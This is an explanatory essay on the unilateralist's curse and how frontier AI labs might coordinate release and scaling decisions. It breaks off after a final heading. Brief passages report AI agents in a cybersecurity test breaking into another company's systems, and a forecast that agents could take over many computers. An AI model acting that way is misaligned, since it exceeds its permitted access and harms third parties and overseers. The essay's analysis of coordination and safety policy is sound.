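# Three ways to follow the principle of conformity, and what each asks of an AI developer

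## The unilateralist's curse and the principle of conformity

The unilateralist's curse is a problem in group decision-making that arises when several actors can each take a risky step alone, so the step happens whenever the most optimistic of them favours it. Suppose five companies have each trained an AI model of similar strength that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Each company asks whether releasing its model would do the world more good than harm. Four conclude that attackers would gain more than defenders, and they keep their models in-house. The fifth, in good faith and after careful work, concludes the opposite and releases its model. Attackers now have the capability even though four of the five companies decided against release.

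The fifth company may be right and the four cautious labs mistaken. But if the same five face this kind of choice repeatedly, whichever lab most overestimates the benefits of acting will decide for everybody each time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, built a small mathematical model of it and proposed that an actor in this position should become less willing to act alone.

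### The model

There are N actors, and each can take the step without the others. The step has a true value V*, positive if it would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows V*. Each actor sees only an estimate, which equals V* plus a random error of its own, and each acts if its estimate is above zero. (How good a step must look before an actor takes it is the actor's action threshold; here the threshold is zero.)

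Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. When the true value is negative, an actor rightly holds back so long as its error is no larger than −V*, which has probability F(−V*). If the errors are independent, the probability that all N hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. So the probability that somebody acts is

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and V* = −1, so the harm is as large as a typical error. A lone actor wrongly acts only if its error exceeds +1, which happens about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.841 to the fourth power, or 0.501, so the chance that at least one acts is 49.9%. (Bostrom and colleagues put this chance above 50%, but the difference is too small to matter here.) With five actors, the chance that at least one acts is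 58%.

| Actors able to act alone | Chance that someone takes a harmful step (V* = −1) | Chance that nobody takes an equally good step (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 40.4% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 82.2% | under 0.01% |
| 20 | 96.8% | under 0.01% |

The two columns start equal and diverge as the number of actors grows, because a harmful step needs only one actor to misjudge it, while a good step goes undone only if every actor does. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, also prove that the first column approaches 100% as actors multiply, unless errors have a maximum size and the step is worse than that maximum, in which case no actor misjudges it badly enough to take it.

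How harmful the step is matters as much as how many actors there are. With five actors, the chance that somebody acts is 84% at V* = −0.5, but only 11% at V* = −2. The expected loss, which is that chance multiplied by the size of the harm, is 0.42 at −0.5, 0.58 at −1 and 0.22 at −2. The curse therefore does the most damage when the harm is about the size of the actors' typical error. Much more harmful steps are rarely taken because they usually look harmful to everyone, but this depends on the normal curve, which makes very large errors very rare. It also depends on how accurately the actors can measure. If better testing halved the typical error, the chance that at least one of five labs took a step at −1 would drop from 58% to 11%, the same as for a step at −2 with the original error.

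The actors in this model have no bad motives. They all want the same thing and would stop if they knew the true value. Self-interest can also produce harmful releases, as Bostrom and colleagues note, but that happens because the actor gains while others lose, or because it overrates its own gain. The curse also does not require actors to be optimistic on average, since the model's errors are as often too pessimistic as too optimistic. A field of optimists would do worse, and a field of pessimists might do better because their pessimism could offset the curse, but the curse is a separate effect.

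The curse comes from selecting the highest estimate. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, shows that the judgment of a group as a whole improves as the group grows, if people's errors are independent and each person is more likely to be right than wrong. But the highest single estimate gets worse as the group grows. With five actors and V* = −1, the average of the five estimates will tend to lie near −1, while the highest will on average be about +0.16, slightly positive even though the true value is negative.

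Some historical cases fit this pattern. In 1859 Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits brought from England to Australia, saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have imported them. The rabbits went on to strip large areas of farmland. The case of *The Progressive* is harder to judge. In the late 1970s this American magazine worked out and printed the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, when by most accounts four governments knew it and each had chosen to keep it secret. The magazine's staff thought that nuclear secrecy shielded policy from public scrutiny, and that ending this mattered more than the help publication would give to countries seeking a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues decline to say whether publishing was a mistake. That seems right, because their model shows that people will act alone too often over many cases, but not which of them were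 wrong to do so.

### The winner's curse

The idea comes from auction theory. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why firms had earned so little from drilling rights they had won by sealed bids in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988) retells their explanation in *The Winner's Curse*. A tract holds the same amount of oil whoever buys it, and each firm's experts estimate that amount. Even if the estimates are right on average, the firm with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win, and the highest estimate is the most likely to be too high. So the winner overpays, or at least earns less than it expected.

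Max Bazerman and William Samuelson tested this with business students in Boston, who bid in 48 auctions for jars of coins and other small objects. Each jar was worth $8.00. The students' average guess was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the winners lost about $2 on average even though the group was too pessimistic. Similarly, someone in a field may take too great a risk even if most people in it are cautious.

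Bidders in this kind of auction should also be more cautious when they have more rivals, but in experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin they bid more aggressively. Groups of three to five made about 65% of the profit that theory predicted for rational players. Groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction, where the theory predicted a profit of $4.68. In a related experiment, construction managers, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better than students.

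The evidence from real oil leases is more mixed. One study of 1,223 Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1969 found that they lost money on average and that 62% of the tracts were dry. Another study, using different assumptions about prices and interest, found that the firms made money overall, though 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding lower. Thaler reads both as support for the winner's curse, but the second supports only its milder version.

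Robert Wilson, who shared the 2020 economics prize, showed why rational bidders tend to bid below their own best estimate of what an object is worth (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020). They do this to avoid overpaying, since winning suggests that their estimate was too high. One of the three ways to escape the unilateralist's curse uses the same kind of adjustment.

The two curses differ in who bears the loss. An oil company that overbids loses its own money and finds out that the well is dry. When a lab misjudges a release, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in it, and the lab may never learn how much of the later damage its model caused. Labs will therefore learn less caution from the market than bidders do.

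### The principle and its conditions

Bostrom and colleagues call a situation unilateralist when each member of a group can take or block a step whatever the other members do. Their advice to anyone in such a situation who is acting for the common good is to "reduce your likelihood of unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" to the point where, *ex ante*, one would expect the curse to disappear.

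*Ex ante* means judged on what the actors can know before they see how things turn out. A reckless release that happens to end well is therefore no argument against the principle, nor is a cautious refusal that happens to leave the world worse off. The test applies to a policy, and considers whether there would still be too many steps, or now too few, if everyone in such situations followed it. A rule of never acting unless everyone agrees would fail because it would leave good steps undone.

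A single actor does not suffer from the curse, so it can serve as the benchmark. At V* = −1, it acts wrongly 16% of the time. For five actors together to do no worse, each must cut its own chance of acting from 16% to about 3.4%. No actor can aim for that figure directly, because none knows that V* is −1. Each has to adopt a general rule that gives the right results across all the values the step might have. This is why the principle is stated in terms of expectation, and why there is more than one way to follow it.

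The same problem arises in reverse when a good step needs everyone's consent, because one actor can block it by mistake. In a Norse myth, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if every object in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses and he stays dead. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can likewise block a resolution. If five actors must all consent to a step with V* = +1, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is again 58%. Under the principle, a lone objector should therefore doubt its own judgment, as a lone enthusiast should. Most of what follows concerns risky steps that any lab can take alone, but a safety agreement that fails without every lab's signature is a spoiler case.

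The argument rests on conditions, and the figures above hold only where these do:

- The actors care about the common good. Bostrom and colleagues mean by this, at least in part, the wellbeing of everyone whose interests count morally, and they leave open how to add it up and whether other things matter too.
- The step is worth the same whoever takes it. In the example, a release by the fifth lab does exactly as much good or harm as a release by the first would have done.
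- The errors are independent. One lab's mistake makes another lab's mistake no more likely.

The model also doesn't account for degrees of action or repeated action. Either someone acts or nobody does, and a second release after the first adds nothing. The curse can apply even when others can undo a step, because undoing it wastes their effort and some of the harm may come before anyone notices. Permanence just makes a mistake worse. Whether AI labs meet the three conditions is a separate and contested question.

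Bostrom and colleagues offer three ways to comply with the principle. In *collective deliberation*, the actors share their data and reasoning before any of them decides, hoping to resolve their disagreement. In *epistemic deference*, each actor adjusts its estimate to account for what its peers believe, or what they must believe if its own choice is decisive. Under a *norm of restraint*, each actor keeps its own opinion but follows a shared rule or group verdict when it acts.

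The 2016 paper lists the middle approach as "epistemic deference" but discusses it under the title "meta-rationality". The first name is more useful to a reader because the approach changes the actor's belief. The paper calls the norm of restraint "moral deference", and the accompanying slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". A lab that defers epistemically comes to think less of its planned release, while a lab that follows the norm may still think the release is a good idea but holds back anyway.

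### Release decisions and scaling decisions

Labs that train models at or near the most capable level of the day, often called frontier labs, face two choices of this kind.

A release decision is the choice to make a trained model available outside the lab, in full, in part or to selected users. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes release decisions as determining whether a part of a system becomes available and to whom. The parts include the model's code, its training data and its weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) presents the options as a spectrum. At one end, users can only send requests to a model on the developer's servers; in the middle, the developer gives access to researchers or other approved users; at the other end, anyone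 may download the weights. A developer can cut off a customer's access to its servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

Recent releases fall between full release and none. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to the public. It gave access to selected technology partners so that they could strengthen their defences before less careful developers caught up, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. That September, OpenAI took a more open course with its model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out a plan to make the model available soon but initially limit its advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. A lab in the five-lab example, then, seldom faces a plain yes-or-no choice. It may be able to release some of the model to some people, and the harm it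 risks depends on how much it releases and to whom.

A scaling decision is the choice to start or continue a training run meant to produce a more capable model. It comes earlier, and fewer people outside the lab can see it. OpenAI made several in the summer of 2026. After agents running one of its cybersecurity tests broke into another company's systems, it paused certain frontier training for two weeks. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding successful attempts, for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security, as Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* recounts.

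Scaling a model can be dangerous even if nobody outside the company can use it. OpenAI's break-in happened during a test, with no customer involved. OpenAI accordingly counts unauthorised action by the model itself as a danger during internal development as well as after release, and Anthropic, replying to the same press report, said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. That report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources. Some employees at the two companies think the problems can be fixed, while others want the training of new models to stop altogether. These accounts of what insiders believe don't settle how dangerous the models are, but they show that well-informed colleagues with much the same evidence reach opposite conclusions about whether to continue.

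## Pooling judgments before anyone acts

Suppose the five labs in the opening example had talked before any of them released a model. One has found that its model can break into a common type of server. Another knows that the owners of those servers are slow to install fixes, and a third has caught criminals trying similar attacks with older models. The fifth lab, the optimistic one, has a high estimate because it knows none of this. If the others told it, it might well hold back without a rule requiring it to.

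Bostrom and colleagues call this sharing of data and reasoning "a first line of defense" against the curse, and their 2013 working paper describes fully shared information as ideal wherever actors can achieve it. The actors in their model disagree only because their estimates contain different errors, so pooling the data gives them all the same estimate and leaves no optimist to act on a different one. The pooled estimate is also better than any lab's own, because independent errors partly cancel (with five equally good estimates, the typical error falls by more than half). A lab that only becomes more cautious avoids some harmful releases but also gives up some good ones, while better information can reduce both kinds of mistake.

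### When a group talks before it votes

*Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2022) models where opinions come from, and reaches a more favourable conclusion about discussion than earlier jury theorems suggested. Those theorems long made discussion look useless or even harmful. If a large group finds the truth by voting anyway, discussion adds nothing, and it may make people's errors less independent, while the classic theorem assumes independence.

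In this model, a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct. The group has a fixed set of sources, which can be facts, arguments or anything else that bears on the answer. Each source gives a noisy number that averages +1 if the first option is correct and −1 if the second is. Each member sees only some of the sources, adds up their numbers, and backs the first option if the total is positive and the second if it is negative. Before the vote, members share some of their sources and take in some of what others share.

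If there are five sources and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, a member who sees one source is right 69% of the time, and a member who sees all five is right 87% of the time. No group of any size can beat 87%, because the evidence itself is sometimes misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that a large group can approach this limit without discussion if every member has more than an 87% chance of seeing each source (the two figures match by coincidence). Few real groups are that well informed. Discussion greatly weakens the requirement, because members who missed a source can get it from someone else. In one simulation, members had only a 20% chance of seeing each source, a 50% chance of sharing each one they had, and an 85% chance of taking in each one that others shared. The accuracy of such groups approached the limit as they grew, while groups of the same people who did not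 talk stayed well below it.

Discussion helps because voting alone wastes evidence. A fact that eight members know sways eight votes, even if it is no stronger than a fact that only one member knows. A member with a great deal of evidence gets one vote, the same as a member with hardly any. Some facts matter only in combination, such as a model's skill at attacking a type of server and how slowly the owners of those servers fix them, and if no member knows both, no vote reflects the danger.

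But discussion can also make a group less accurate. In simulations with groups of nine, Dietrich and Spiekermann found five patterns in which discussion made a correct majority less likely, each time because some evidence counted for too much. In the simplest, each member holds one source that nobody else has. Without discussion, their majority is right about 89% of the time, and if everyone shared everything, it would be right 93% of the time. But if each member has only a 50% chance of sharing, each shared source influences many votes while each unshared source influences only one, and the group can do worse than if nobody had spoken.

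Much the same happens when members share little but listen well. In one example, members share only one source, which happens to be misleading, and everyone absorbs it. A correct majority becomes a wrong one, even though the evidence as a whole pointed the right way. Discussion can also do harm when members share or absorb some sources far more readily than others, or when one member does nearly all the talking. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore recommend that everyone share a substantial part of what they know and that the group favour no piece of evidence over another. Their simulations support this conjecture, but they have not proved it.

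Unlike this group, labs do not vote, so any of them can act whatever the majority thinks. A discussion that pulls everyone towards one piece of evidence makes a vote worse, because the vote loses the benefit of independent views. But when labs can act alone, independent views make a harmful release more likely. If all five labs adopted one lab's estimate, the chance of a harmful release at V* = −1 would drop from 58% to 16%, the same as for a lone actor. So even a poor discussion could prevent harmful releases if it brought the labs' opinions together.

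The exception is a discussion in which labs mainly share evidence in favour of going ahead. Dietrich and Spiekermann's wider model allows for such one-sided sharing. The labs would all grow more optimistic at once, and could end up worse off than if they had not talked.

### Where talking runs out

Bostrom and colleagues do not expect deliberation alone to remove the unilateralist's curse, because communication takes time and money, and actors may not know who else is able to act. These are smaller problems for frontier labs than for most groups, because there are few such labs and each can name most of its rivals. But a lab may not know which rival has an unreleased model with the same dangerous skill, and it would need to know this to invite the right people to deliberate.

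Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, faced a harder version of the problem. In 1939 he noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the process, so a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were running similar experiments, and he resolved to tell nobody. He could hardly have consulted them, because asking whether they would keep the idea secret would have revealed it to anyone who had missed it. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Consulting more physicists in Britain would probably not have corrected either error, because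 sharing evidence helps only if someone in the group has the evidence that matters.

A frontier lab has Rotblat's difficulty in a milder form. Its best proof that a model is dangerous may be a working method for making the model do harm, such as a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards. Scaling decisions are even harder to discuss. To explain why the next training run might produce a dangerous jump in ability, a lab may have to describe the technique behind the jump, which a rival can then copy.

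Bostrom and colleagues note that decision-makers often still disagree about a project's net value after thorough briefing and joint discussion. Dietrich and Spiekermann's model leaves out such disagreement, because its members always reach the same opinion when they have the same evidence. The split among the lab employees in Mills's report suggests that real people don't always do so. Some of their disagreement may be about values, such as how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against faster medical research, and more data would not settle that part.

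### What the labs have shared

Frontier labs have nonetheless shared a good deal since 2025, mostly technical facts. They have shared much less of their judgment about whether a particular model or training run is a good idea, and they have accepted almost no obligation to act on what other labs tell them.

| When | Arrangement | What the participants pooled | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Frontier Model Forum agreement | Facts about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Members, but only in how they use what they receive |
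| Summer 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models | Facts, in the form of test results | Nobody |
| Ongoing in 2026 | Government institutes test several labs' models | Facts, mostly between one lab and one government | Nobody, where testing is voluntary |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | A verdict that tools for slowing down should exist | Nobody |
| September 2026 | Amodei's essay and the replies | A verdict that the industry should pace itself | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own pledges to admit evaluators |

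The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit supported by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and "capabilities of concern", which include skills relevant to biological weapons or cyberattacks and a model's ability to act on its own (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). In February 2026 *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test datasets for prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity.

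The agreement limits what a member may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and doing safety research. None concerns whether or when to release a model, or how large a model to train. A member could learn through this channel that a rival's model has a dangerous skill, then test its own model for the same skill. It might change its mind about a release as a result, but the members have no procedure for reaching a view together.

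The information also covers dangers but not benefits, so the sharing is uneven in Dietrich and Spiekermann's terms. For a risky release, this probably pushes members towards caution. That is the right direction if the curse is the main worry, but it could also delay a release that would do good.

The Forum does not include Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer. In February 2026 it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that the agreement's full text was not public, so readers could not tell whether or how the members would enforce it.

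In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic did something closer to what Bostrom and colleagues have in mind. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings in August. One company's tests might catch a kind of problem that the other's tended to miss, so the exchange could expose errors in how a lab measures danger as well as fill gaps in its data. But the models had already been released, so the results came too late to inform that decision. Repeating the exercise on an unreleased model would be a real test of collective deliberation, though it would require a company to show its main rival a product before launch.

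Government testers avoid that problem because they do not compete with the labs. Anthropic (2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, among the outside organisations that have tested its models. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a July 2026 newsletter article by aicentral, reports that CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, many of them before public release.

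It is less clear whether this testing pools anything between labs. According to the newsletter, results circulate across the group. But Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that many developers already have voluntary, bilateral channels with the US government (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). If the channels are bilateral, each lab sees mainly its own results, and an institute that has tested five labs' models may be the only body that can compare them. The institute could warn the fifth lab in the opening example that four others had found the same skill and held back, but a lab in a voluntary arrangement could still release its model.

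### The calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace ...", as quoted by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed it. They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, since each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not ask for a pause. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

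The signatories understand the technology as well as anyone. They agreed that a brake should exist but not on when to use it or whether using it would help, as their comments in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* show. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

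Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives his two main reasons. First, AI systems now help to build their successors, which shortens the time between generations and leaves safety research behind. Second, the July break-in, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, convinced him that existing safeguards were too weak. He warned that a slightly more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could seize the internet within "6 to 12 months" by taking over large numbers of computers. The break-in is well documented, but the warning is one executive's forecast, and he runs a company that competes with OpenAI.

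He proposed three steps:

- Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier lab, with access like that of an employee.
- Labs in democratic countries would receive an antitrust waiver so that they could agree on limits to the rate of progress.
- Governments would seek agreement with China, beginning with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and possibly going as far as a full pause.

Embedded evaluators would mainly add facts. Rivals have little reason to trust a lab's own account of its safeguards, but evaluators who watch training from the inside can check it. If one organisation had evaluators in several labs, it might also notice when two labs disagreed only because one had seen something the other had missed. Whether it could tell them would depend on the confidentiality terms it had signed. An agreed limit on the rate of progress would go beyond deliberation by binding the labs that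 accepted it to a shared verdict on scaling.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Anthropic had committed to admitting evaluators, and Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. These pledges go further than stating an opinion, but each company made its own and can withdraw it. The endorsements did not set a common limit on training.

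Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that the company had spent several weeks discussing safety coordination with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a general slowdown, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Even if a pool of American labs shared everything they knew and agreed to wait, a Chinese lab able to take the same step could still release a model based on its own estimate.

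Checking whether everyone is keeping their promises is also difficult. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares Amodei's proposed limit with Cold War arms treaties. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they could not. Countries could also count each other's missiles by satellite. But from outside, a data centre training a more powerful model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Embedded evaluators could partly solve this for the labs that admit them, which is a good reason to put them in place before any agreement on pace.

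After that, there was mostly separate action and a push for legislation. On 30 November Amodei announced a second essay with five principles for AI laws, including a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. In the same post, quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He counted the delay among the steps Anthropic had taken on its own. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei regards the five principles as a minimum.

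Amodei's turn to legislation is consistent with what he wrote in September. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him arguing then that regulating all US frontier companies would be the most effective method because it would reach those unwilling to cooperate. So even the leading advocate of coordination among labs doubts that voluntary coordination is enough.

### What rivals may discuss

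Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The main US statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade in its first section. Holland & Knight's lawyers warn that a pacing agreement could be characterised as a deal among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing protections, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, would only partly cover such a deal. The companies would also have to consider private lawsuits, trade secrets and their duties to shareholders.

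Labs have had little official guidance. In December 2024 the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which described some arrangements that regulators would normally leave alone. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to aicentral.

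The closest model is the two agencies' 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information. They said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information, such as signs of an attack or defensive measures, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They distinguished this from information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. Mondaq's legal commentary *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* finds the statement useful for technical sharing between AI labs, but not a clear answer for coordination on the pace of development, model capabilities or release timing.

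This puts the line in an awkward place for collective deliberation. A lab can probably tell its rivals how users have tricked its model into writing malicious software. It is on much less certain ground if it tells them it plans to release the model in March and asks whether that is wise, because it would be revealing a strategic plan and inviting competitors to influence the timing of a product. Yet the second conversation is the one needed to counter the curse. The Forum's nine permitted uses stay on the safer side of the line, and Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

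Antitrust officials have mostly said the labs need no special exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any frontier lab that has a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held that job before him, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate safety collaboration and that companies can make safe products without coordinating. These remarks don't settle whether labs may agree on how fast to train.

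Lehane has said that OpenAI does not need a waiver for its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while Amodei has asked for one. The two positions are compatible if the talks concern safety practices and Amodei's waiver would cover limits on pace. In September 2026, Congress was considering a narrower exemption. According to Asianet Newsable, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed letting AI companies warn one another about systems that escape human control, dangers in biology and cybersecurity, and Chinese firms' efforts to take data. Bloomberg, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill. If it passed, the exemption would protect the exchange of facts, but a joint decision to delay a release or a training run would still carry most of the legal risk.

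Restricted releases can raise antitrust questions too. An analysis in ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, argued that Anthropic's arrangement with selected partners for Claude Mythos Preview might breach the Sherman Act. According to aicentral, it also noted that AI companies had previously overstated security risks to justify restricting access. A lab that restricts a model out of caution therefore has to show that it is not simply favouring its partners.

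### Who gains when rivals coordinate

Some of the resistance to a waiver is about power more than legal detail. In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues raised the objection that if the principle of conformity makes it easier for groups to act together, it may help already powerful groups the most.

Their example is a cartel of mafia bosses, each of whom can destroy it by withdrawing. This is a spoiler case, so under the principle a boss who thinks the cartel has become a mistake should doubt his own judgment and stay, even though society would be better off if he left. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government study of the Vietnam War. Most of the people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have concluded that he should keep quiet. The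 people most likely to favour the leak, such as the American public and opponents of the war abroad, had no access to the papers, so they would have had no vote.

Critics of the AI labs make a similar argument. A writer in The American Conservative contends that coordinated pacing would create a cartel, because only large companies could afford to follow the accompanying rules. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have also questioned whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the biggest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. aicentral describes how this could happen without bad faith, because a company that helps set the safety threshold for a kind of model also gains influence over whether a competitor's model can pass it. The objection is strong against a joint decision on release or scaling, since a few firms would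 be deciding together how much AI everyone else gets and when, but much weaker against sharing jailbreaks, which restricts nobody's output.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that the result depends on who counts as part of the group. If Ellsberg had consulted not only the people able to leak the papers but also others, including those affected by the war, he might have found a majority in favour of leaking. On voting, they add that some people are unable to take a step only because they once judged it a bad idea and never acquired the means. Similarly, a meeting of frontier labs leaves out everyone who thought building frontier AI was too dangerous to attempt, so the labs' pooled judgment is likely to be more favourable to going ahead than that of equally well-informed people outside.

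The natural remedy is to bring in outsiders, such as government testers, embedded evaluators and smaller developers. They would have to be independent, and critics already dispute the independence of some evaluators. The American Conservative alleges that METR has financial ties to people close to Anthropic, although METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator that depends on a lab for that much income would be poorly placed to speak for outsiders.

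Each new participant also makes it harder to keep dangerous information secret. The Forum has so far dealt with both problems by admitting few companies and limiting what they discuss, so each member still makes its own release and scaling decisions.

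## Correcting one's own estimate for the views of peers

Under epistemic deference, a lab that learns its rivals disagree treats their disagreement as evidence about its own planned step and acts on the corrected estimate. It can do this without anyone else's permission or data, which is useful when secrecy and competition law limit what rivals can tell each other.

### When a lab knows what its peers think

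Suppose a lab starts with even odds that a release would do more good than harm. It runs tests that give the right answer 75% of the time, and the results point towards release, so it is now 75% confident. A rival runs its own, equally reliable tests on the same question and gets the opposite result, which leaves it 25% confident. If the labs exchange these figures, each can work out what the other's tests showed. The results cancel, so both labs should move to 50%.

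The same arithmetic works for five labs. A favourable result triples the odds that the release is good, and an unfavourable one divides them by three. With one favourable result and four unfavourable ones, the odds fall to 1 to 27, or about 3.6%. The optimistic lab should lower its estimate from 75% to that figure. Its four rivals should lower theirs from 25% to the same figure, because each rival has learned of three more unfavourable results and one favourable one.

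Averaging the five opinions would give 35%, which is far too high because it ignores that four labs independently finding the same problem is much stronger evidence than one lab finding it. When labs agree, an average is too moderate. Two labs that are each 75% confident on separate evidence should both be 90% confident after exchanging views.

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved a general result about such exchanges. Suppose two people begin with the same probabilities for everything (a common prior), then learn different facts and update rationally. Suppose also that each knows the other's new probability for some event, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end (common knowledge). The two probabilities must then be equal. If a lab stays at 75% after hearing that its rival is at 25%, the rival learns that the lab's evidence is stronger than the rival had assumed,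 and should revise its own figure. The exchange can stop only when neither learns anything from the other's latest figure, and by then they agree.

Peers who correct their estimates for one another's views may still agree on a poor answer. For example, two labs might each hold one digit, 0 or 1 with equal chance, where a release is harmful exactly when the digits differ. Each lab knows only its own digit, so it puts the chance of harm at 50%. Sharing these estimates teaches the labs nothing, because they already agree, but sharing the digits would show whether the release is harmful. So exchanging opinions can't always replace pooling data.

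Bostrom and colleagues doubt that Aumann's theorem has much bearing on real disagreements. They regard the common prior as a particularly doubtful assumption. Two labs might read identical test results differently because one began by thinking that new tools usually help defenders more than attackers and the other began by thinking the opposite. Neither would learn anything about the model from the other's opinion. (The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people can rationally keep different priors only if they also disagree about where those priors came from. A lab would then need some reason to think that its own starting point had the better origin.)

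Common knowledge is also hard to achieve. Whatever stops labs from sharing data can also stop them from sharing honest probability estimates. A lab that wants a rival to delay a product has a motive to exaggerate the danger, and the rival knows this. Critics have accused AI companies of overstating security risks for commercial reasons, and a lab that believes the accusation will discount what its competitors say.

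### Whether to move towards a peer who disagrees

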